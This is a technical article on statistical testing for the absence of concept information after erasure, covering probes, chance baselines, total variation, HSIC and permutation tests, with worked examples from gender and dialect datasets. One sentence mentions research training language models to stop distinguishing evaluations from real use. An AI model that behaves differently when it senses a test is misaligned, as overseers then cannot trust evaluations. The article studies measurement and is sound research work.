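# Statistical testing for the absence of concept information after erasure

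## What a claim of absence after erasure says

Concept erasure means editing a machine-learning model's internal representations so that nobody can read a chosen attribute from them. Researchers use it to keep gender or race out of automated decisions. They also use it to test whether a model relies on some information, by removing that information and observing what changes. Both uses require a claim that the attribute is gone. Statistical testing for absence concerns the evidence for that claim, which is harder to obtain than evidence that the attribute remains.

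*Bias in Bios* (2019) introduced a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. Google's language model BERT turns each biography into a vector of 768 numbers, which its last layer computes at a marker opening the text. This vector is a *representation*, meaning a vector that encodes an input at some layer of a model. The *concept*, written C, is the labelled attribute to remove, here gender. An *eraser* is a fitted map that edits representations to remove the concept. A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict the concept from the representation. The *probe class* is the set of classifiers a claim is about, for example all linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the 768 numbers with a threshold. Both *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) and *LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues,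 use this set-up.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks as probes to predict gender from the vectors. The probes reached 99.4% accuracy before erasure and 54.1% after it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports about 56% after erasure with a different method, which preserves more of the information about profession.

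Whether 54% or 56% is low depends on the *chance level*, the score a probe would get if the representation and the concept were independent. In one common version of the data, 53.7% of the biographies are labeled "male", so a probe that always answers "male" is right 53.7% of the time. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses this majority share as the chance level.

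Comparing a probe's accuracy with the majority share can miss information that remains after erasure. Suppose an erased representation takes only two values, each for half of the biographies, and women make up 43% of the biographies with one value and 49.6% of those with the other. The representation carries information about gender, but men are the majority for both values, so the most accurate probe possible always answers "male" and scores 53.7%, the same as the majority share. If the two genders are weighted equally, a probe that answers "female" only for the second value is right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for any constant answer. The *advantage*, written A, is therefore more useful. It is a probe's true accuracy on balanced classes minus one half, where true accuracy means accuracy over the whole population of biographies, which a test sample can only estimate.

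### Three separate samples

An honest check uses one sample of biographies to fit the eraser, another to train the probe, and another to score it.

A probe is scored on fresh data because its score on its own training data may reflect only memorisation. A linear probe on 768 numbers can generally reproduce any labelling of 769 biographies, even a random one.

The need to fit the eraser and train the probe on separate data is easier to overlook. Suppose an eraser makes the average vector of the men equal to the average vector of the women. The two averages are then exactly equal in the sample used to fit the eraser, but they still differ a little in the population, because sample averages are not population averages. A linear probe trained on the fitting sample cannot pick up this difference, whereas one trained on fresh biographies could. Reusing the sample therefore biases the check towards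 finding the concept absent.

Published protocols follow the design to different degrees. To erase part-of-speech information from language models, Belrose and colleagues fitted the eraser on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) and evaluated on another four million. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) drew 12,000 examples for each language setting and split them into 7,200, 2,400 and 2,400. They fitted the eraser on the largest part, used one smaller part only to decide when to stop training a probe, and scored on the other. The probe therefore learned from the same examples as the eraser. Their eraser works in successive steps, and they selected the step whose test score was closest to chance within a limit on damage to other information. The best of several noisy scores tends to look better than it is. They describe their scores as measurements under a fixed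 probe protocol, not as guarantees. Simai and colleagues strictly take the highest accuracy among three restarts of the probe as each leakage figure, but they are more lenient in reporting only the run, out of five, with the best trade-off between leakage and usefulness.

### Three strengths of claim

"Gender is gone" can mean that a particular trained probe fails to predict gender from the representation, that no probe in a stated class can predict it, or that the representation and gender are statistically independent. Papers often switch between these meanings.

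When a trained probe fails, it shows only that one function, with one architecture, training run and amount of data, could not predict the concept. *Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) shows how little this may rule out. After an eraser designed to defeat linear probes was applied to BERT's vectors for individual words, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting masculine or feminine association fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, slightly below chance. Yet the words kept much the same neighbours. The correlation between a word's original gender bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601, and a standard measure of association with career and family words fell from 1.17 to 1.13. A probe that classified words by their neighbours would presumably still have done well.

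*Guardedness* is the property that no probe in a stated class predicts the concept better than a constant guess, whatever its weights, including weights that no training run has found. Belrose and colleagues prove that for linear predictors it holds exactly when the classes have the same average vector, and their eraser enforces this equality. A claim of guardedness has to specify both the probe class and the measure of success. Suppose that on some coordinate the men's values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the women's follow one with the same mean and standard deviation 3. The averages agree, so the representation is linearly guarded. But a probe that predicts "female" whenever the value is more than about 1.6 from the mean, in either direction, is right 74% of the time on balanced classes. Even a one-sided cut-off, which is a linear classifier, is right 62% of the time.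 This does not contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses on the predicted scores, such as cross-entropy, and not about accuracy.

Independence means that the erased representation has the same distribution among women as among men. Simai and colleagues include it in their definition of successful erasure. Akbari and colleagues express it as the condition that no function of the representation, from a sufficiently rich family, covaries with any function of the concept. Independence implies guardedness for every probe class, and guardedness implies that each probe in the class fails. Neither implication holds in reverse, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) makes this point for the linear case.

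Even if every probe that anyone could run failed, the information might still be present. Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, which no feasible computation would decode. All practical probes would then perform at chance, even though the representation still determined the gender. This may be harmless for someone who worries only about ordinary downstream classifiers, but "gender is gone" would be false as a statement about information.

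In this dataset, full independence from gender also requires losing some accuracy on professions. *TaCo* (2023) reports that profession alone predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy, so a representation that identified every profession perfectly would still allow gender to be predicted that accurately, however good the eraser.

### The best possible probe

On balanced classes, independence comes down to a single number. Write P₁ for the distribution of the erased representation among women and P₀ for its distribution among men. Whatever its internal workings, a probe amounts to a region S of the representation space in which its answer is "female". With half the biographies from each gender, its accuracy is

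½ · P₁(S) + ½ · (1 − P₀(S)) = ½ + ½ · (P₁(S) − P₀(S)).

Only the difference P₁(S) − P₀(S) depends on the probe. The largest value of this difference over all regions is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, or TV. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) defines it in the same spirit, as the largest discrepancy that any test can attain. Hence

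best possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2, and best possible advantage = TV/2.

Each point in S contributes the women's density minus the men's density at that point, so the best S contains the points where the women's density is higher and omits those where it is lower. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) gives this rule, under which the optimal adversary guesses the likelier group, and the same accuracy bound. In the example of the two bell curves, TV is about 0.48, and adding half of that to ½ gives the 74% above.

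TV runs from 0, when the two distributions coincide, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) relates TV to the smallest achievable balanced error. Independence is therefore the claim that the best advantage is exactly zero. *Fair Representation* (2021) uses the equivalence in the other direction and treats a small TV as a guarantee that group membership is hard to predict.

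If the two densities were known, one could compute TV directly. *Fair Normalizing Flows* makes this possible by designing the encoder so that the densities are computable. For BERT's vectors the densities are unknown, and a trained probe gives only a lower bound on TV. If the probe has an advantage of A, TV is at least 2A, but it could be larger by an unknown amount.

### Reading a probe's score

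A probe's advantage must be estimated, so the usual terms of statistical testing apply. Suppose a probe is right on 520 of 1,000 new biographies, half about women and half about men.

The *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test is designed to refute, here that the probe's true accuracy is 50%. The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For a score of 520 out of 1,000, it is about 0.11. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result would count as "not significant".

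A false positive is a conclusion that gender is present when the probe has no true advantage, and a false negative is a failure to detect an advantage that exists. The conventional 0.05 threshold limits only false positives, but false negatives are the more serious error for anyone claiming that gender is gone.

*Power* is the probability that a test reaches the conclusion it is designed to reach when that conclusion is true. If the probe's true accuracy were 52%, this test, which is designed to detect leftover gender information, would detect it only about one time in three. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the probe's advantage is zero.

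A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible true values, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a fixed share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 520 correct predictions out of 1,000, the interval is about 49% to 55%, so the probe may have no advantage over chance or an advantage of as much as five percentage points.

Avitan and colleagues count a setting as "at chance" when the probe's score is within half a percentage point of the majority share. With 2,400 test examples, the 95% interval extends about two points either way, so a probe labelled "at chance" may still have a true accuracy a point or more above the majority share. Saillenfest and Lemberger test on nearly 100,000 biographies, a quarter of their 399,423, so the standard error (the typical size of the sampling fluctuation) is at most 0.16 points. Their score of 54.1% is more than three standard errors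 above their chance level of 53.5%. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that some gender information survived.

All of these quantities describe the trained probe. A narrow confidence interval around zero advantage would show that this probe fails, but we could infer nothing about TV from it unless the probe were close to the best one. If a probe beats chance on fresh biographies by more than sampling error can explain, however, that shows TV is above zero, no matter how many other probes fail. *PROBE* (2026), a study of erasure in text-to-video generators, states this rule for its own method: recovering the concept demonstrates incomplete erasure, while failing to recover it does not prove removal. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives failure more weight, treating the failure of all attempted probes as strong, though defeasible, evidence of absence. The strength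 of that evidence must depend on how varied and how well trained the probes were. Whether any finite sample can bound the performance of the best possible probe is a harder question.

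## The view that a probe at chance is enough

Papers on concept erasure usually base their claims on one procedure. Researchers apply the eraser, train a new nonlinear probe on the edited representations, and compare its test accuracy with the share of examples in the most common class. If the two match, they call the concept erased.

The probe has to be new because many erasers work by defeating a probe of their own, and a different classifier may still be able to read the concept. Avitan and colleagues credit the procedure to Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Simai and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that later classifiers may still recover an attribute that adversarial training had seemed to remove. The paper thus treated a probe's success as evidence that erasure had failed. Later literature makes the weaker inference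 that erasure worked because a probe failed.

There is still a good case for accepting a probe at chance as enough evidence of erasure. If the worry is that a hiring model will pick up gender from its inputs, the probe is a relevant test because both are classifiers trained in the ordinary way on finite datasets. A small probe network also trains quickly and needs no assumptions about how the data are distributed.

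Finally, accuracy allows very different erasers to be compared on one scale. Avitan and colleagues let each eraser reduce accuracy on other information by at most five points. Their probe then scored on average 18.6 points above the majority share after LEACE, the linear eraser of Belrose and colleagues, and 13.7 points above it after INLP, an older linear method. The margin was 4.0 points after Obliviator, the nonlinear eraser of Akbari and colleagues, and 0.0 after MANCE++, the strongest version of Avitan and colleagues' own eraser. Gaps this wide make the ranking useful even if it is doubtful that a score of zero means the information is gone.

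### How the MANCE and Obliviator papers measure leakage

Avitan and colleagues call the majority share the floor and define leakage as the probe's test accuracy minus the floor. They count a probe as at chance if its accuracy is within half a point of the floor, above or below. Simai and colleagues are less strict and describe their score of about 56% for gender as "approximately random-chance".

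The text experiments on MANCE cover 39 settings, pairing each of thirteen language models with three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. Each setting also has a control concept, such as profession, and a budget, which is the largest acceptable drop in accuracy on that control. With a budget of one point, MANCE++ reaches chance in 19 of the 33 settings where it can stay within budget. With a budget of five points, it reaches chance in 34 of 38 such settings. Obliviator reaches chance in 13 of 39 settings under either budget. For gender alone, with a budget of five points, MANCE++ reaches chance on 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator on none.

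These counts come from a fairly weak probe, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps. MANCE erases a concept by repeatedly training a larger network, with 512 hidden units and 800 training steps, to predict the concept and then shifting the vectors against its predictions. A smaller network of the same general kind is therefore not a demanding test of MANCE.

The averages can also be misleading, because leakage values can be positive or negative and cancel out. With the five-point budget, the mean for MANCE++ is 0.0, but four settings miss the half-point threshold. Two are above the floor, by 0.9 and 0.6 points, and two are below it, by 0.8 and 0.7.

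The probe's accuracy also often equals the floor exactly. Avitan and colleagues tested a one-step eraser that equalises the class averages and then deletes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread. For sycophancy, the probe's accuracy after this step matched the floor to a tenth of a point in twelve of the thirteen models. A probe that gave a mixture of answers would rarely match so closely on 2,400 test examples, so it most likely gave the same answer to every input. A probe should do this when no information about the concept is left, but with unbalanced labels it may also do so when a good deal is left.

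Akbari and colleagues use a harder test. They train a network with two hidden layers of 128 units from three random starting points, and a support vector machine (SVM) under seven settings. The SVM classifies a new point by a weighted vote of training points, in which nearby points count for more. The settings control how fast a point's influence fades with distance and how strictly the SVM fits its training data. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy from the ten runs as the leakage. The highest of several noisy scores is biased towards finding leftover information, so a maximum near the majority share is better evidence of absence than a single score near it.

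Akbari and colleagues checked this set of probes against a network with five hidden layers and against random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Neither recovered more than the original ten runs. The five-layer network's accuracy on its training data also fell almost to the majority share as erasure went on. A flexible classifier can usually memorise its training examples, so this failure suggests that the vectors for men and women have come to overlap. They concede that some classifier will probably always be able to memorise finitely many points in many dimensions, and that the result is meaningful only if the probe's flexibility is reasonable. They nonetheless conclude that Obliviator "consistently achieves full concept erasure".

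Other papers make narrower claims about erasure. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trains language models to stop distinguishing tests from real use, and describes a failed probe as "reduced accessibility to a specified decoder class" rather than complete erasure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) limits its claim about erasure to what a linear probe can read.

With this wording, the view is hard to fault because it is limited to what the experiment measured. But researchers often need a broader claim. Someone who removes information to test whether a model relies on it has to know that the rest of the model, which is a different decoder from the probe, can no longer decode it.

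### Networks at chance, an SVM at 80%

A probe can perform at chance even when another classifier can still recover the concept. In their experiments on gender in BERT's vectors for the biographies, Akbari and colleagues used a simplified eraser, a single network with four hidden layers and without Obliviator's repeated refinement. Their network probes performed at chance after erasure, but an SVM in which each training example's influence fades quickly with distance reached about 80% on the same representation.

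A lot of gender information remains after erasure. If the SVM's true accuracy is 80% and men make up 53.7% of the biographies, its advantage over chance on balanced classes is at least 0.28, regardless of how its errors are split between men and women. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then at least 0.57.

They next passed the erased vectors through Obliviator's refinement step, which here reduced the number of dimensions, and trained the network probes again. The networks then did about as well as the SVM. The refinement computes its output from the erased vectors alone, so it cannot have added information about gender. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the networks had failed because they were difficult to train on the unrefined vectors. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the refinement is itself a nonlinear map, and a network of that size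 may have been unable to represent both the map and the classifier. Either way, the networks scored at chance while most of the information needed to tell men from women was still there.

An eraser may leave men and women in many small, interspersed clusters without making the two distributions equal, and Akbari and colleagues warn that such a shuffle may be reversible. A classifier that compares each point with its close neighbours can use these clusters, whereas a small network may learn broader boundaries that miss them. The word vectors that Levy and colleagues studied may be a milder case of this, since they kept much the same neighbours after a linear probe had fallen to chance.

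Using several kinds of probe and reporting the best score works in this case, because the SVM was one of the ten runs and it caught the leftover information. However, the procedure gives no way to tell when the set of probes is large enough. *Refit the Probe* cites earlier work in which a kernel-based eraser blocked one nonlinear classifier but not another. Avitan and colleagues measure leakage only with small networks, so they could miss the kind of leftover information the SVM found in any of the settings they count as at chance.

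I do not think a standard network's failure to recover the concept shows that the information is absent, although a defender could also argue that most classifiers ordinary users train downstream would then fail as well.

An SVM is an off-the-shelf classifier, and people routinely reduce the number of dimensions before training a model. Either would have been enough to recover the concept.

### Unbalanced labels

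Comparing a probe's accuracy with the majority share has another weakness, which adding more probes cannot fix. As the earlier biographies example showed, information can survive even when no classifier beats the majority share. The effect is small in that example because the labels are nearly balanced, and it grows as they become less balanced.

Akbari et al. and Simai et al. both use DIAL-SENTIMENT, a collection of tweets of which 36.93% are labelled African-American English and 63.07% Standard American English. Suppose that after erasure the representation only sorts the tweets into two cells of equal size, and that African-American English makes up 46.93% of the first cell and 26.93% of the second.

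Standard American English is the majority in both cells, so the most accurate probe gives that label to every tweet. It is right for 53.07% of the first cell and 73.07% of the second, which averages to the majority share of 63.07%. Measured leakage is therefore zero even for the best possible classifier.

On balanced classes the result is different. The first cell contains

½ × 0.4693 / 0.3693 ≈ 63.5% of the African-American English tweets, and

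½ × 0.5307 / 0.6307 ≈ 42.1% of the Standard American English tweets.

A probe that predicts "African-American English" for the first cell and "Standard American English" for the second classifies 63.5% of one group and 57.9% of the other correctly. Its balanced accuracy is about 61%, an advantage of 0.107 over chance.

The leftover could be larger still. Suppose that all the African-American English tweets fall into one cell together with an equal number of Standard American English tweets, and that the remaining 26.14% of tweets, all in Standard American English, fall into the other. No probe can beat 63.07% here either, yet the representation identifies the dialect of more than a quarter of the tweets with certainty, and the best balanced accuracy is 71%. This arrangement is the worst case. If the rarer label has share p, a best possible accuracy equal to the majority share is compatible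 with a balanced accuracy as high as

½ + ½ · (1 − 2p)/(1 − p).

For gender in the biographies this comes to 57%. For a concept that holds in 5% of cases it is 97%.

Rare concepts do occur in published evaluations. Avitan and colleagues also erased forty attributes from representations of celebrity photographs. After LEACE alone, their nonlinear probe's accuracy was already at the majority share for baldness, moustaches and pale skin, but 37 points above it for being male. The first three attributes may have been easy to erase, but a probe that predicted "no" for every photograph would have had the same accuracy on them.

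Defenders of this view have a good reply to the problem, because the fault lies in the baseline, not in the use of probes. Researchers can give the two labels equal weight and take 50% as the chance level, or choose a dataset such as DIAL-MENTION, whose dialect labels are already balanced. If they use weights, they have to apply them in training as well as in scoring. In the example with two equal cells, a probe trained for plain accuracy predicts "Standard American English" every time. Its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%, so rescoring its predictions would not reveal the remaining dialect information. Its estimated probabilities might, since a well-fitted probe would put the chance of African-American English at 0.47 in one cell and 0.27 in the other.

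A defender might instead keep the majority share as the baseline, arguing that this representation doesn't help anyone guess a tweet's dialect. That is true if only the total number of correct guesses matters. But a moderation filter that removed every tweet in the first cell would remove 64% of the African-American English tweets and 42% of the others, and people use erasure to prevent this sort of disparity.

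## The view that the probe must be compared with shuffled labels

A probe that has learned nothing may score 47% on one test sample and 54% on the next. Some researchers therefore reject comparisons with a single number, such as 50% or the majority class's share of the examples. They argue that a probe's score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the distribution of scores expected by chance. To obtain this distribution, they repeat the analysis many times, each time shuffling the concept labels to break any link between the labels and the representations.

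The older alternative is to calculate how likely a probe is to reach a given score by chance. Suppose a probe is tested on 200 biographies, half of them about women. If each answer has a one-half probability of being right, independently of the others, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. The probability of 113 or more right answers is then about 4%, and the probability of 112 or more is slightly over 5%. The probe therefore needs at least 113 right answers, or 56.5%, for its score to be significant at the 0.05 level, and a score of 55% would not be significant.

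The binomial formula is sound only when researchers score one finished probe, once, on unrelated examples. Many studies don't meet these conditions. They may use *cross-validation*, which divides the data into parts called folds, trains the probe on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test. They may also report the best of ten probes, or test on several texts by the same author.

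Even the average score with shuffled labels can differ from the textbook value. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) uses the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which should be 0.5 by chance. In one of its four conditions, the shuffled controls averaged 0.436, with a standard deviation of 0.063. A score of 0.45 with the real labels would look worse than chance there, although it is slightly above the shuffled average.

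Such details matter little when the signal is strong. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, trained probes to tell which dataset a brain recording came from. The AUC was 1.000 with the real labels and averaged between 0.488 and 0.506 with shuffled labels. After erasure, though, the score with real labels is usually close to chance, so the conclusion can depend on the exact center and width of the chance distribution.

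### The permutation test

A *permutation test* turns the comparison into a p-value:

1. Run the analysis with the real labels and record the score, for example the probe's cross-validated accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the representations as they are. The number of examples with each label stays the same.
3. Run the same analysis with the shuffled labels and record the score.
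4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1).

If 29 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, p is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03. Adding one to each count includes the real labelling among the 1,000 being compared. Otherwise p could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. *Persistence is not Independence* (2026) points out that the smallest possible p from B shuffles is 1/(B + 1).

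The test relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every arrangement of the labels was equally likely to be the real one. If three of six biographies are about women, there are 20 ways to assign three "female" labels to the six vectors. Each assignment can be scored by the average of the "female" vectors on some coordinate minus the average of the "male" ones. If the vectors carry no information about gender, all 20 assignments are equally likely to be real, so the real assignment has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the highest score, barring ties.

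The same reasoning holds for any number of examples. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) states formally that if the null hypothesis is true, then given the pooled data, the observed labelling is a uniform draw from all labellings with the same group sizes. The real score is then one of B + 1 scores produced in the same way. It is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call such a test exact because the limit on false positives holds at every sample size, not only approximately in large samples.

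The argument holds regardless of how the vectors are distributed, how many coordinates they have or how those coordinates are correlated. It also holds when the probe is poor, although the test then has little power. A poor probe does not cause too many false positives.

Adding shuffles can reduce the test's power. With 19 shuffles, p can be 0.05 or less only if the real score exceeds all 19 shuffled scores. With 38 shuffles, it must exceed all 38, which is harder, because a single shuffled score at least as high would give p = 2/39, or 0.051. With 39 shuffles, one such score is acceptable, and the power jumps back up. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) shows this zigzag in simulations with 10,000 datasets for each number of shuffles. The swings shrink as the number of shuffles grows. Choosing a number of shuffles B for which 5% of B + 1 is a whole number, such as 99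 or 999, avoids the dips.

### Control tasks measure something else

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) also uses random labels, so their method is easily confused with a permutation test. According to Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026), they were concerned that a probe's accuracy reflects both what the representation encodes and what the probe can learn by itself. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn the task only by memorising words, but a flexible probe can score well because the same words appear in the test text. Hewitt and Liang subtract this score from the probe's accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity.

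In a permutation test, the shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to the test data, so even a very flexible probe scores around chance on average. The spread of those scores shows how much scores vary by luck, while a control task measures the probe's capacity.

The two also give different advice about which probe to use. Selectivity favours simple probes, because it guards against crediting the representation with what the probe itself learned. A claim of absence needs a more capable probe, because a weak probe's failure is little evidence that the information is missing. High accuracy on a control task would therefore be reassuring. It would show that the probe can at least memorise individual words from their vectors, though not that it could find every kind of pattern.

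### A test without a probe

Researchers can also leave out the probe and measure dependence directly. The usual measure is the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC, which asks whether examples with the same label have more similar representations than examples with different labels. For n examples, let K be the table of similarities between every two representations. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let L be the table that contains 1 where two examples share a label and 0 where they do not, and let H be the matrix that subtracts averages. Then

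HSIC = (1/n²) · tr(K H L H),

where tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With two labels in equal numbers, the formula reduces to

HSIC = ¼ · (average similarity of same-label pairs − average similarity of different-label pairs),

if each example also counts as a pair with itself.

With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the population value of HSIC is zero only if representation and concept are independent. HSIC can therefore detect differences that remain after an eraser equalises only the averages. In the earlier example, men's and women's values on a coordinate have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, two random men have an average similarity of 0.58, two random women 0.23, and a man and a woman 0.30. Same-label pairs average 0.40, which is 0.10 more than mixed pairs, so HSIC is about 0.025.

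HSIC computed from a sample has no fixed chance level. Every example is perfectly similar to itself, and these self-pairs count as same-label pairs, so the formula gives a small positive number even when there is no dependence. The size of this number depends on the sample size and the data. Shuffling the labels solves this because the self-pairs inflate the shuffled values by the same amount as the original value.

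Simai and colleagues ran this test on the two dialect datasets. They drew 20 separate subsamples of held-out tweets and shuffled the labels 500 times for each. On BERT's original vectors, the test rejected independence in all 20 subsamples, even with only 1,000 tweets in each. After erasure, it rejected independence in none of the 20 at that size. They report that HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-MENTION and 67 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. These figures are cautious because they compare the upper end of the uncertainty range after erasure with the lower end before it.

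The result on BERT's original vectors shows that the test can detect dialect information when there is plenty of it. The result after erasure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Simai and colleagues train their eraser to minimise an approximation of HSIC, the same kind of measure the test uses. On DIAL-MENTION, where the majority share is 50.1%, a classifier that labels each tweet by its nearest neighbours reached 57.3% after erasure, and a support vector machine reached 56.0%. These probes presumably learned from far more than 1,000 tweets, which gave them an advantage over the HSIC test. Even so, their results show that the erased vectors still contained dialect information that ordinary classifiers could use and the HSIC test did not detect.

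HSIC can also miss dependence in practice. Akbari and colleagues describe it as a search for two functions, one of the representation and one of the concept, that vary together. To make this work with finite samples, they assume that any dependence has a smooth structure. If the representations of men and women formed many small, interspersed clusters, they would violate that assumption. A common rule sets the kernel's width to the median distance between examples, which would be much larger than such a cluster. The kernel would then barely distinguish between members of neighbouring clusters. HSIC would be nonzero but could be too small to detect in any realistic sample.

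### What each shuffle has to repeat

A permutation test is exact only if researchers analyze the real and shuffled labels in the same way. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, states the rule as "every step that reads labels belongs inside the permuted analysis". Alve writes about health prediction from wearable sensors and phones, but the rule also applies to probes.

Training is the most obvious step that uses labels. In cross-validation, the probe must be retrained for each shuffle, because some of the chance variation in its score comes from what it learned in training. Braun compared false positive rates with and without retraining, in simulations of a method for detecting whether a language model was trained on benchmark questions. With a permitted rate of 5%, a bootstrap, which resamples the test items but keeps the trained probe, gave false positives in 3.0%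 to 8.7% of cases. A permutation test with retraining gave 2.0% to 2.5% under the same conditions.

Braun avoids training thousands of separate probes by using *ridge regression*, a linear method that penalises large weights. Its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. The matrix depends only on the representations, so the researcher computes it once, and each shuffle then takes one multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 24 layers and 2,000 examples take seconds on a laptop. This shortcut doesn't work for nonlinear probes, but if the probe was trained on a separate sample, the researcher can avoid retraining by keeping the probe and shuffling only the test labels. This test is also exact, but it concerns only that one trained probe, and on unrelated examples it will usually agree closely with the binomial calculation.

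Dividing the data into folds often uses the labels too. Researchers usually stratify the folds, meaning that they give each fold the same share of each label. Folds balanced for the real labels will not be balanced for shuffled ones, and the imbalance can push scores below 50%. The extreme case is holding out one example at a time. With 100 women and 100 men, holding out a woman leaves 99 women and 100 men. A probe that has found no information and predicts the majority label will wrongly predict "male". The same happens in reverse when a man is held out, so its accuracy is 0%. Unbalanced folds cause a milder version of this, which lowers the shuffled scores and makes an ordinary real score look impressive. Alve therefore rebuilds the folds for every shuffle.

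Choosing the best of several models has a larger effect. Alve simulated studies of 40 participants in which the features carried no information about the outcome, and in each study reported the model that did best in an internal check. When Alve selected the model once and then shuffled labels for only that model, the false positive rate was 0.067 with one candidate, 0.100 with four and 0.240 with eight. Repeating the selection for every shuffle kept the rate at 0.040 with eight candidates. These rates are rough because each comes from only 25 to 30 simulated datasets, but the mechanism is clear. Repeating the search raised the cutoff for the top 5% of the chance distribution from an AUC of 0.667 to 0.719, and the same search had also raised the real score.

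Akbari and colleagues report leakage as the highest accuracy from ten probe runs. This figure would need to be compared with a chance distribution made up of the highest of ten accuracies under each shuffle. Those chance maxima lie above the majority share, so a reported maximum slightly above it may be what complete erasure would produce.

Choosing among layers raises a similar problem. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, looked for the first layer of a protein model at which a probe can identify drug-binding sites. They used each shuffle at all 48 layers, because neighbouring layers have similar representations and their scores rise and fall together. Separate shuffles for each layer would have hidden this. On shuffled labels, the natural rule of announcing a signal when three consecutive layers exceed their 5% thresholds gave false alarms in 12%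 to 17% of cases. Requiring five layers lowered the rate to 4% to 7%. Someone who erases a concept and then probes every layer for its return faces the same correlations.

#### Sample size

The comparison scores and the real score also have to come from samples of the same size. Braun's method splits a set of comparison questions in two, trains probes to tell the halves apart, and subtracts the result as a baseline. In one of two simulators, the false positive rate was 0.217 when the baseline used half as many questions as the main comparison, and 0.067 when the sizes matched. The other simulator showed no such difference. This baseline is a placebo comparison, not a shuffle, but accuracy depends on sample size in both.

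When a probe is compared with shuffled labels, a smaller sample makes it easier to conclude that the concept is absent. A score of 58% on 200 balanced test examples has a p-value of about 0.014. With only 100 test examples, the shuffled scores would be more spread out and about 7% of them would reach 58%, so the same score would no longer be significant evidence of leftover information.

Braun also warns against treating an estimated baseline as if it were known. On real models, the baseline varied more from one random split to another than the shuffled scores did, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times as large. Including that variation raised the only significant p-value in the study from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A researcher who shuffles the labels once and reports the real score minus the shuffled score has the same problem, because a single shuffle is one draw from a wide distribution.

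#### Examples that belong together

Exchangeability fails when examples are related. Suppose a dialect dataset contains 50 tweets from each of 40 authors, and each author writes in only one dialect. The dataset has 2,000 tweets but only 40 independent labels. Shuffling labels tweet by tweet gives different labels to tweets by the same author, so the shuffled scores will cluster too tightly around chance. The right procedure is to shuffle labels across authors, so that all tweets by one person receive the same new label.

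In Alve's simulations, each participant contributed between 8 and 30 related recordings, and the features again carried no information about the outcome. Tests that treated every recording as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of cases, and adding participants did not help. Tests that shuffled whole participants gave false positives in 2.5% to 10% of cases, which is consistent with the intended 5% given the small number of simulations.

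Measurements taken in sequence cause a similar distortion. *Persistence is not Independence* compares free shuffling of a time series with shuffling in contiguous blocks, which keeps neighbouring values together. On one dataset with 14 variables, the standard deviation of the chance distribution was about thirty times smaller under free shuffling than under block shuffling. Vectors for successive words in a text are also related, so researchers who erase a property of words should be careful about shuffling word by word.

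When the label varies within a group, it should be shuffled only within that group. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues permute labels within each protein, so each protein keeps the same number of binding sites. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses sets of six matched profiles and shuffles the group labels within each set.

*AgentFairBench* also describes a case in which shuffling labels cannot detect discrimination. One of its statistics depends only on the highest and lowest scores in each set. Shuffling labels within a set changes neither score, so every shuffle ties with the real labelling and p is always 1, however much the agent discriminates. The benchmark's software blocks the test for that statistic. A careless reader could otherwise mistake p = 1 for perfect evidence of no discrimination.

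#### The eraser

The test uses the same erased vectors for every shuffle, because its hypothesis concerns the vectors that the real eraser produced. Alve's rule might seem to require fitting a new eraser each time, since an eraser also reads the labels. But the original vectors contain plenty of information about gender, and an eraser fitted to shuffled labels would leave most of it in place. The shuffles would then show what happens when an eraser removes a meaningless label from data that never contained it.

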